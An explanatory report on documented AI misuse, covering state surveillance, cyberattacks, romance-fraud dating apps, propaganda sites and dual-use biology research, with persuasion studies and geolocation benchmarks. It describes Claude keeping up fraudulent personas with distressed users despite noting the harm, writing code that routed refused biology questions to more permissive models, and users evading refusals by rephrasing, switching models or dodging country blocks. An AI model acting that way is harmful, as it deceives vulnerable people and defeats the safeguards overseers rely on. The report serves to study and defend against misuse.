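A police academy student asked Claude for a weekly stability report, and Claude refused. When the student rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which meant intercepting them before they could file a petition, summoning them for coercive talks, or watching their movements and messages. A cyber police unit used Claude Code to track public opinion, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors.

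A state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad. It asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers these requests the most serious part of the case, because someone planning an operation at those places would want such details. The bureau also wrote a manual describing its method, which included a prompt for making Claude act as an intelligence analyst for the state.

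Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked unevenly. One user got past a refusal by asking again, and another got help over many sessions without any intervention. An AI company cannot see what happened to the ten citizens.

AI mostly saved the state labour. Anthropic says that a Chinese religious affairs unit once had many teams of analysts but is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a system for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national networks. At the consultant's request, the system produces a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. When two security units in Iran openly asked Claude to profile people, it refused, but it often helped them program tools for doing so.

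### Locating people from fragments

Anthropic also tested how well models do this kind of work in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Its premise is that the work of searching protects most people from being found. The data are often public or for sale, but an analyst has to put them together.

For the first test, the researchers generated posts and messages by invented members of protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, spread over WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. In 200 tasks, models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people would interest an investigator. The researchers scored both parts with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall (R), the share of the right answers that it finds:

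$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A model that finds all ten true links but also claims ten false ones has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so a model can't score well by linking everyone to everyone. Claude Mythos Preview scored highest on both parts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, linked accounts about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks, but did worse than them on the hard ones, where people hid their tracks better.

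The difference in speed may matter more. A typical task contained 37,000 words, which would take a person about two and a half hours just to read, so an analyst could read three such files in a working day. Mythos Preview delivered its full assessment in about 11 minutes, and a single copy could finish about 130 in 24 hours. The invented posts were repetitive and somewhat unnatural, though, so Anthropic uses the scores to compare models, not to measure how well they would do on real people.

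Two further tests used real data. In one, models had to say where 6,000 Flickr photos were taken, without a search tool or hidden location data. In the other, they could search the web and had to use one week of anonymised posts from 2010 to find where 1,697 Twitter users lived.

| Model | Photos, median error | Photos placed within 1 km | Homes, median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
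| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

Anthropic compared the models' results on the photos with those of players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess a location from street-level images. The top 0.01 percent of players had a median error of 151 km. The two Mythos models beat them by a wide margin, though the comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures and could look around in them.

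The results for the Twitter users are less alarming than the medians suggest. An error of 20 km is small enough to identify a city but not an address. For 135 users, or 8 percent, at least one of the six models tested guessed a location within a kilometre of home. Anthropic attributes 23 of these to luck, and another 95 users had more or less given their location away by naming a dormitory, a street or a local venue. The remaining 17, only 1 percent of all users, gave themselves away through details such as slang, bus lines and sports teams. When the models saw only a user's pseudonym, they did no better than a fixed guess of New York, so they hadn't simply memorised the data.

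A real investigator would face fewer limits than the models did in these tests. Anthropic restricted their web searches and didn't let them build up a file over several rounds, and it suspects that they would otherwise have done better. No analysts did the same tasks with and without a model, so none of the tests directly measured how much a model would help them. On the Twitter task, the open-weight models came close to the best closed ones. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, had a median error of 31.0 km.

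### Acting on networks, or only reading

The two espionage campaigns depended on AI that could act, because Claude had to send commands to the victims' machines, read the results and try again. This activity leaves evidence in both the AI company's logs and the victim's network. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the attack went on long enough to trigger detection, and Microsoft found the Russian group on hotel networks.

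Most of the surveillance needed only analysis and text from the AI. In the Syrian case, other software collected the messages and a person sent the replies. The state supplied everything else, including the databases, the police and the relatives in Xinjiang. The cyber police unit is a partial exception because Claude Code queried its database directly, but an official could have pasted in the results by hand, more slowly. The people under surveillance had no network logs to check and may never learn that anyone compiled a file on them.

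Surveillance is also harder to recognise from the request alone. A newspaper, a human rights group and a secret police bureau may all ask for a summary of this week's posts about a protest. They differ in who is asking and what happens to the people in the summary, and a model usually has only the user's word for either.

### The four measures against a state

A question-only system that also blocked home-made wrappers would have hindered the spies most, because GTG-1002's operators would have had to do hours of work themselves instead of only reviewing it, and the Russian group couldn't have left its rebuilding to agents. It would have done little against the surveillance, since a system that only answers questions can still produce dossiers, translations and recruitment messages. An output filter had a reasonable chance of catching the Russian malware but a poorer chance of catching GTG-1002's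 jobs, which looked harmless. Claude's uneven refusals suggest that surveillance requests are difficult to filter too. Verified access would have forced the users to invent better identities, which intelligence services know how to do, and the Iranian units used Claude even though Anthropic blocks access from Iran. Isolated deployment would have kept them all away from Claude, but a state can build or buy its own model, or download one like Kimi K3. The Malian platform already runs on local models, so banning the consultant who designed it didn't affect its operation.

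## What 832 banned accounts show about chat and agent access

The notable cases that Anthropic describes at length reveal little about what ordinary misusers ask for, or how much it matters that an AI system can run commands itself. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published a broader study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study is directly relevant to question-only systems because people who used only the chat window looked about as dangerous as people who used an agent.

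### From accounts to a catalogue of techniques

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned others during the year, but Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail about the user's activities to classify. Because one person can open several accounts, the 832 accounts may belong to fewer than 832 people.

They summarised what each account's user had done, extracted the individual actions, and matched them to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK has 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting in, avoiding detection or stealing data, and lists specific techniques under each. For example, a request for code that disables a virus scanner belongs to a technique called "Impair Defenses". The 832 accounts yielded 13,873 matched actions across all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.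 The median account used 16 techniques.

The mapping records which techniques an account used but not how much of the work the AI did on its own, because the catalogue has no entry for an agent that combines techniques and decides what to do next. Someone who asks Claude for a single command to reach a neighbouring machine can therefore be recorded under the same technique as someone whose agent moves through a network for hours.

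### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

$$\text{risk} = T + V + I, \qquad T \le 35,\; V \le 35,\; I \le 30$$

T, for threat, covers how clear the user's intent was, how skilled they were, what intelligence Anthropic had on them and how they tried to avoid detection. Claude graded skill from the user's prompts and tool use. V, for vulnerability, covers how much the model could help with the requested harm, and through which interface. Coding agents and the API, which lets other programs use a model, earn the most points here because they can automate actions. I, for impact, covers the actual or potential consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators.

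Risk formulas usually multiply such parts, but Guru and colleagues added them so that incomplete cases wouldn't be overlooked. For example, if someone with obvious intent builds working malware but Anthropic finds no victim, the account gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. Adding these gives 60, whereas multiplying them would give zero. The resulting score ranks cases by how much attention they deserve. The drawback is that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

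### What the users wanted

Most of the accounts sought help with preparing an attack or hiding it.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing attack capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | 6.5% |

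The 54 accounts in the last row had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique was as strong a sign of a dangerous user. Part of the difference probably comes from how the score is defined, since someone already moving through a victim's network has shown clear intent and has probably done some damage.

Skill was a much weaker guide. In Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. But a model's grades for skill are not very reliable, because a beginner may look like an expert in the session record if Claude did expert work for them.

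The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are becoming more dangerous, and point out that attackers used AI more for work inside victims' networks. Searches for user accounts on those networks rose 8.9 percent and automated data theft rose 6.2 percent, while help with developing capabilities fell 12 percent.

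Those changes are modest compared with the jump in risk, but a threshold can make a modest change look dramatic. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding six points to every score would produce the whole jump. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. Their claim that the number of attackers is growing does not follow from a rising share of risky accounts among those selected.

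### Chat window, API or coding agent

Four in five of the banned accounts had used Claude Code. Guru and colleagues compared users who used only the chat window, only the API or only agentic coding tools, and found no statistically significant difference in their risk profiles.

This suggests that removing an AI system's tools would prevent less misuse than one might hope. Someone who wants malware mostly needs the code, which a chatbot can supply as text. The people using 69 percent of the accounts wanted this kind of help, and many of them could have got much of it without an agent.

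Equal average scores don't prove that removing tools would be useless, because the score counts the interface. In an invented example, Claude Code earns 12 points, the chat window earns 4, and both groups average 47 in total. The chat users then averaged 43 on everything else, and the Claude Code users 35. As long as the chat window earns fewer points, equal totals mean that the chat users scored higher on something else, such as intent or harm, so the two groups differed in more than their tools.

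The way Anthropic found and selected the accounts could hide a difference between chat and Claude Code users. Suppose 1,000 people misuse the chat window, 1,000 misuse Claude Code, and 100 of the chat users and 400 of the Claude Code users do serious harm. If only serious cases leave enough detail to classify, the study will include only those 500 people, and the two groups will look equally dangerous even though the Claude Code users were four times as likely to do serious harm.

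The users also chose their own interfaces rather than being assigned them at random. A skilled intruder may be happy with a chat window because they can run the commands themselves, while a beginner may choose Claude Code because they can't. Taking away agent access would slow the intruder a little and might stop the beginner altogether. An experiment could measure this by randomly giving volunteers of similar skill either an agent or only a chat window, then comparing how far they get in the same practice network in a day.

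The API users blur the comparison further because they can attach their own wrapper. Guru and colleagues expect this surrounding software to become what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers, as it did for GTG-1002. That would be hard to reconcile with the view that tools don't matter, but it is compatible with their finding about interfaces if the important factor is whether any software acts on the model's text, rather than which product the text came from.

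### A public list of attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* is a public list compiled from published reports of attacks, rather than from one company's accounts. It covers attacks in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. Miessler (2026), who built the list, explains in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that the aim was to find out how much attackers really use AI.

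By 17 November 2026 the list held 289 attacks. AI ran 25 of them on its own, partly ran 67, and only assisted a person in the other 197.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI ran all or part |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

Each entry has a grade for the evidence that the attackers used AI. The 146 "confirmed" cases rest on a statement by the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as the company's logs or recovered prompts. In the 110 "strong" cases, a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. The 33 "suspected" cases have weaker evidence, sometimes only the attacker's boast. Even the top grade doesn't require a second source, and only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers, which means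 many confirmed cases depend on a single organisation's account.

The list also includes only cases that people noticed and wrote up, a limit stated in its introduction. Reports more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, but some of that increase may come from investigators looking harder. The kind of case has also changed. All five entries for 2023 involve faked voices or faces, and an agent has little to do in such cases.

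Still, publicity alone can't easily explain the rise in attacks run by AI. If one had been discovered in 2024, it would have been so remarkable that somebody would very probably have published it. The count of zero for that year is more reliable than the count of 79 for 2026, and together they are decent evidence that these attacks increased, though it is uncertain by how much.

### The Swiss attacks

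On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first attacks with AI agents. Its notice, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, describes frameworks that search for weaknesses, choose attack tools, evaluate the results and plan the next step. They exploit easily guessed passwords and known flaws, and switch to another known method when they encounter a defence.

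According to the notice, every attack the agency knew of had succeeded. Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, told the public broadcaster SRF that four of five confirmed attacks had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *Swiss cyber chief*). Three of the five targets were operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes power, water and telecoms suppliers, and two of those three attacks succeeded. There were no major outages, and nobody knew who was responsible.

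The count then grew quickly. On 2 December, Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reported attacks on ten institutions. Three attacks succeeded, against a cantonal authority, an IT service provider and an educational institution. Attacks on five other cantonal authorities and two financial firms failed. Five days later, Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026) reported twelve cases, including a successful break-in by researchers earning a bug bounty. The number of successes probably fell from four to three because the later counts cover only critical infrastructure and leave out small companies that had come forward voluntarily.

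The apparent success rate dropped from 100 percent to 30 percent in eight days, probably because organisations notice thefts sooner than failed attempts, and the first notice prompted others to check their logs. The agents are unlikely to have got that much worse in a week. Early figures on any new kind of attack are likely to overstate its success rate for the same reason.

The NCSC sells no AI models, so it has no commercial reason to make them look powerful. But outsiders can examine little of its evidence. The only victim to identify itself, the University of Lugano, lost data on about 8,000 users. Its operations director, Alan Valnegri, told SRF that the logs pointed to an automated attack because the intruder had opened all the files at once. An ordinary script could do that too, so this is better evidence of automation than of AI.

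*Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites similar reports from other governments. Britain's cybersecurity agency reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and Italy's response team describes agents that broke into large numbers of systems within hours.

### How common is it?

Nobody has a reliable total of AI misuse. The public list has 80 attacks for 2025, while Anthropic alone had 832 accounts in a single year, and those are only some of the accounts it banned. The comparison is rough, because a user can ask for malware and never attack anyone, but the list must be missing a lot.

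Swiss figures provide a better denominator. According to the NCSC's *Hot topics*, the agency received 27,128 voluntary reports in the first half of 2026, plus 200 mandatory ones about attacks on critical infrastructure, or about eight mandatory reports a week. Twelve agent cases in roughly three weeks is four a week, half that rate. Half is not an estimate of the true share, because the numbers are small and publicity may have led victims to blame AI more readily. Agent attacks are still a tiny fraction of everything people report to the agency, but they may no longer be rare among attacks on Swiss critical infrastructure.

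The NCSC also says that the number of attack agents available online has almost doubled since October, but this is a count of tools, not attacks. Miessler tracks 154 free attack frameworks and has found only 14 of them in real operations.

### What the four measures would have changed

Most of the 832 accounts could still have got the code they wanted from a question-only system, but it would have hindered users who needed Claude to act inside a victim's network and couldn't build a wrapper. An output filter could have caught many requests, since two thirds of the accounts asked for malware. Anthropic now blocks requests such as ransomware development in real time on its most capable models. Anthropic also sends riskier dual-use work through a verification programme, which should deter casual misusers more than people with stolen or invented identities. Isolated deployment would have shut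 out all 832 accounts. All four measures might have failed to stop the Swiss attackers, because a free framework can run on an open-weight model and the NCSC didn't specify in its notice which models they used.

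## Fraud and propaganda that need only text

Malware does nothing until somebody runs it, so in the break-ins it mattered whether the AI system could act on a network. A swindler's love letter or a propagandist's news story only has to be read and believed, though finding people who will believe it can be harder than writing it.

### The dating apps

In April 2026, Anthropic caught a Chinese app studio, GTG-15001, running more than 20 dating apps for American users. Claude played about three quarters of the profiles that users swiped through, though the studio advertised the apps' members as real people. Over two weeks, Claude used more than 4,700 fake profiles to talk with at least 25,000 people, writing roughly 2.36 million messages, or about 170,000 a day. At one message a minute, writing that many would take about 350 people working eight hours a day.

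The conversations earned money because users had a quota for messages and matches, which they refilled with coins bought in the app. The studio instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead users through a fixed series of conversational stages. Its software also faked likes and profile visits, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

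Text alone couldn't convince every suspicious user, so the studio recruited real people and mixed their profiles into the same feed. It paid them to make live video calls and follow users on social media. A user who had seen one match on video had less reason to doubt the others. When these workers wrote messages, a smaller model from another company proposed three replies and the worker tapped one.

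Anthropic doesn't report how much users spent, so the financial damage is unknown. But some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

### Why each exchange looked ordinary

Many people knowingly chat with AI characters on services that tell the model to stay in character. The studio's instructions were similar. Its dating apps were fraudulent because the studio promised real people and charged for access to them, but neither the promise nor the charge appeared in the text Claude received.

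An invented example shows how little one exchange could reveal. Suppose one in every 1,000 exchanges on the dating apps includes a user's complaint that the advertisement promised real people, compared with one in every 100,000 on an honest companion app. A filter that reads a single exchange will almost never find such a complaint on either. An investigator with 100,000 exchanges from each operator would find about 100 complaints on the dating apps and about one on the honest app.

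The studio made it harder to collect that much evidence in one place. It bought access through resellers and rotated accounts, which kept its traffic from all appearing to come from one customer. It also used different companies' models for conversation, reply suggestions and pictures, so no AI company saw the whole operation. Apple and Google review apps before listing them, but part of the interface switched on only during the review, and the studio could hide the link to outside payment services until it ended.

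### Seventy news sites with few readers

The GTG-54002 operation sold propaganda to clients. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that had registered domains for about 70 news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025. The sites posed as independent local newsrooms, with invented reporters. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories.

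Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism. The operation sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, or added politics to a story that had none. Its software requested every article in a fixed format, with three or four links to other pages on the site to improve the site's search ranking. The network published at least 8,913 articles this way, in about 20 languages.

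The network took different political positions for different audiences, which suggests it worked for whoever paid. Anthropic suspects a client with an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but couldn't confirm one. Anthropic also describes a heavy focus on Congo, although the 318 articles about it make up less than 4 percent of the total. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other, which is a better clue to coordination than the number of articles.

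Most of the articles drew little visible reaction from real people. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build an audience. That may be true, but the sites had already been publishing for some time with little result. AI had made the articles cheap to produce, but it had not given people a reason to visit the sites.

### Measuring how far propaganda spreads

Anthropic rated the network Category Two on the six-step scale in *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020). Nimmo starts from the premise that investigators can't measure changes of opinion while an operation is under way, but they can see where its message first appears and whether it spreads to new communities. People have to encounter a message before it can change their minds.

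| Category | How far the message travels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A burst of 15,000 Polish tweets that died within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without a breakout | A pro-Chinese network whose accounts reacted only to each other |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
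| Four | Mainstream media | A false Iranian story about Qatar that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or prominent politicians | A film actor's post linking 5G to COVID-19 |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | The leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, which led to resignations |

A high category indicates potential harm, but the actual effect can be small. In 2016, Russian operatives secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns, which puts the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people joined the anti-Muslim rally, about 60 opposed them, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo defends the rating because an analyst who discovered the plan beforehand would have needed to act quickly.

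The scale works less well for operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it misses those that build relationships instead of trying to go viral. In one of Anthropic's cases, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, then used it to impersonate him in live political conversations with his contacts. Anthropic also rated this Category Two, but someone in Iran who confides in the impersonator can be in danger even if the operation reaches nobody else.

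### A radio station in Bangui

GTG-04001 had an audience from the start because it supplied an existing FM station. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo. According to All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026), an investigation based partly on leaked documents, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, Wagner's former influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service took over in late 2023.

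The operator supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that sounded like the work of a local journalist. The station also traded airtime for places in a Russian training programme for journalists, to get the material onto the national broadcaster. Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and wrote criteria for scoring employees' articles. The operator scored the articles, then asked Claude whom to keep or fire. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the operator described it in neutral terms and carried on. Claude refused to help provoke action against real people by naming them as militants, and the operator switched to anonymous sources.

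Anthropic rated this operation Category Four, the highest rating it gave any influence operation in its September report. That is a little too high, because in Nimmo's scheme a message reaches Category Four by spreading from social media into the mainstream press, and these operators already controlled a radio station. Local news outlets did carry the material, but All Eyes on Wagner found that Politology habitually paid for coverage. In 2024, Politology budgeted $22,750 for 39 articles in the African press, about $583 each, on Joseph Figueira, a consultant for an American aid organisation.

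That campaign portrayed Figueira as an American spy after Wagner fighters seized him, and he spent nearly two years in detention. Radio Lengo Songo published his photograph under a headline announcing the arrest of a spy. Nothing connects the campaign to AI, so the network could do serious harm without it. Claude made the daily writing cheaper for an organisation that had already paid to reach an audience. It is not known how many people listened or whether they believed what they heard.

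### AI against champion debaters

Cheap AI-written text would matter more if it were also unusually convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on its persuasiveness, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

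AI beat every group of human opponents, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
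| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasion. The number of claims would predict the result of a single conversation less well, because averaging removes the differences between people.

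The claims didn't have to be true. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think the other side had lied. This helps propagandists, who can produce false claims faster than true ones.

In the fourth experiment, which tested behaviour, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the policy conversations.

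### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Hackenburg's participants were paid to hear an argument, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and the other usual features, and gave 3,160 American voters at least four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly assigned the voters to three groups for eight weeks.

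In the first group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The second and third groups used the same chatbot without the instruction to do this, but people in the third group had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

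Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on the proposal, these shifts would have changed support by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, ranging from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so hidden persuasion might have won no votes at all.

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, and after five weeks it had done so with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

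### Strong arguments, weak reach

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps: people must receive a message, and then they must accept it. In a simple form, the average effect on a population is

$$\text{average shift} = r \times s$$

where r is the share of people the message reaches and s is how far it moves those it reaches. Hackenburg's experiments measured s under good conditions, with r close to 1. The French agency could publish thousands of articles, but with hardly any readers its r was close to zero, and better writing would have made little difference.

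The chatbot experiment makes it possible to separate the two steps. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall shift of 0.034 by 0.51 gives a shift of about 0.07 among the people it reached. Reaching everyone would therefore have doubled the effect, but only to a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the weakness of a passing remark explains more of the gap than limited reach does.

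Some of the gap may also come from timing. Velez and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, while a hidden remark could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the estimated shift for those reached was 0.14, two fifths of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as causal, but it fits the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

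A company could instruct its chatbot to push harder, but it might get caught. Even with the restrained version, participants were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it. An outside propagandist has a further disadvantage because he doesn't control the chatbot that voters already use. Still, a shift of 1 point could decide a close election. The experiment also used only a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, and did not train the model to persuade. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, doubts that AI will swing elections soon and worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which neither experiment measured.

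The dating apps come closest to the conditions in which AI persuades best. Their users arrived wanting a long private conversation, and the personas sent them up to 94 messages each on average in two weeks. A political operation would struggle to get that much attention from strangers, but romance fraud starts with people looking for company.

### The four measures when text is enough

A question-only system would have changed little in these cases, because Claude supplied text and the operators' own software or staff delivered it. If Anthropic had also blocked home-made wrappers, the dating studio would have had to copy 170,000 messages a day by hand, but the radio station would have been almost unaffected. An output filter would find little to block in a flirtatious message or a slanted article, though it might recognise the forged government documents that the operator in Bangui also produced.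 Verified access could have exposed the dating studio if the check covered its apps as well as its identity, but an advertising agency has a plausible reason to order thousands of articles. Isolated deployment would have kept all three operations away from Claude, but they could have used an open-weight model instead. Cutting off distribution would probably have done more, because Apple and Google can remove a dating app and X can delete fake accounts, although no technology company can stop Radio Lengo Songo from broadcasting.

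## Biological research help, where the answer itself is the danger

A scientist who asks an AI system for help with a virus does the physical work later, in a laboratory, so a system that can only answer questions still gives them everything they want from it. A hacker without a wrapper would have to copy commands for hours, but a biologist may need only one correct explanation of why an experiment keeps failing.

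Dual use makes this harder, because a vaccine developer and a weapons maker can ask the same question about the same failed experiment. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support either purpose. It believes no private company had published such evidence before.

### The five cases

Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and most details of their methods. It says they are working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. All of them had bypassed the controls that block Claude in certain countries.

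In May 2026, someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The research concerned the chikungunya virus's ability to spread and to evade the immune system. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which can cause severe pain for months. Anthropic's filter blocked every exchange. The application suggested that civilians were doing the research at a military institute, so Anthropic looked further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse.

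Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that diverted biology questions to more permissive models, a job the operator had described as reducing unnecessary refusals. Claude also helped edit later documents from the chikungunya project that described the changes to the virus as losses of function. The filter had stopped the original application, but the project continued with some help from Claude.

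In the second case, a researcher sent thousands of messages over several weeks to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the lungs. Related viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but they don't yet spread efficiently from person to person. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two models from the company's weakest class. Anthropic calls their help "primarily clerical", which is an odd description because it included ideas and study design. However, Anthropic also says that neither model could do expert-level biology.

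In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, from the central hypothesis to the statistics. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, disable one of the body's defences. The filter allowed the request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is dated 24 July and the misuse report covers activity up to August, so a customer of an unauthorised reseller was using the new model for this work within about five weeks of that date.

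The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and software for optimising them, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the molecules act on targets involved in paralysis. The other researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to be vague in progress reports about what some of them were. Claude helped both largely unhindered. Anthropic says it intended this, because it built the filter to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were trained people studying new compounds.

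### Suspicion and proof

Some of the coverage claimed more than Anthropic had. Vicens and Baptista (2026) opened their Reuters story, *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, by reporting that the company had broken up attempts to develop biological weapons. Gounder (2026) wrote in a subtitle of *Anthropic report* that the company had blocked five concerning chats. In most of those cases, Claude had actually answered.

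The experts disagreed too. For *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz spoke to two former US officials who had read the report before publication. Andrew Weber, who once oversaw biological defence at the Pentagon, saw in it "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The microbiologist Susan Monarez saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. But Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Volz that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

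Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more sceptical. He told Gounder that all the pathogens were current public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself, and that the US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. To link a project to a weapons programme, he would want to know what the researcher has published, how the institution is funded and whether the country has such a programme. He accepted that hiding one's identity can be a sign of secret weapons work, but said it can also mean a scientist wants the best tool available. An anonymous expert on AI and biosecurity made a similar point about researchers in blocked countries.

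How much a clue such as a hidden identity should count depends on how often it turns up in each kind of project:

$$\text{odds of harm after the clue} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{clue} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Suppose one in 100 of the biology projects that reach Claude from a blocked country belongs to a weapons programme. Everyone there has to get around the block to use Claude, so doing so doesn't make a project any more likely to be weapons work. Even if every weapons scientist took some further step to hide, and half of the ordinary scientists did too, only about two in 100 of the hidden projects would be weapons work. Anthropic's own search is consistent with this. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

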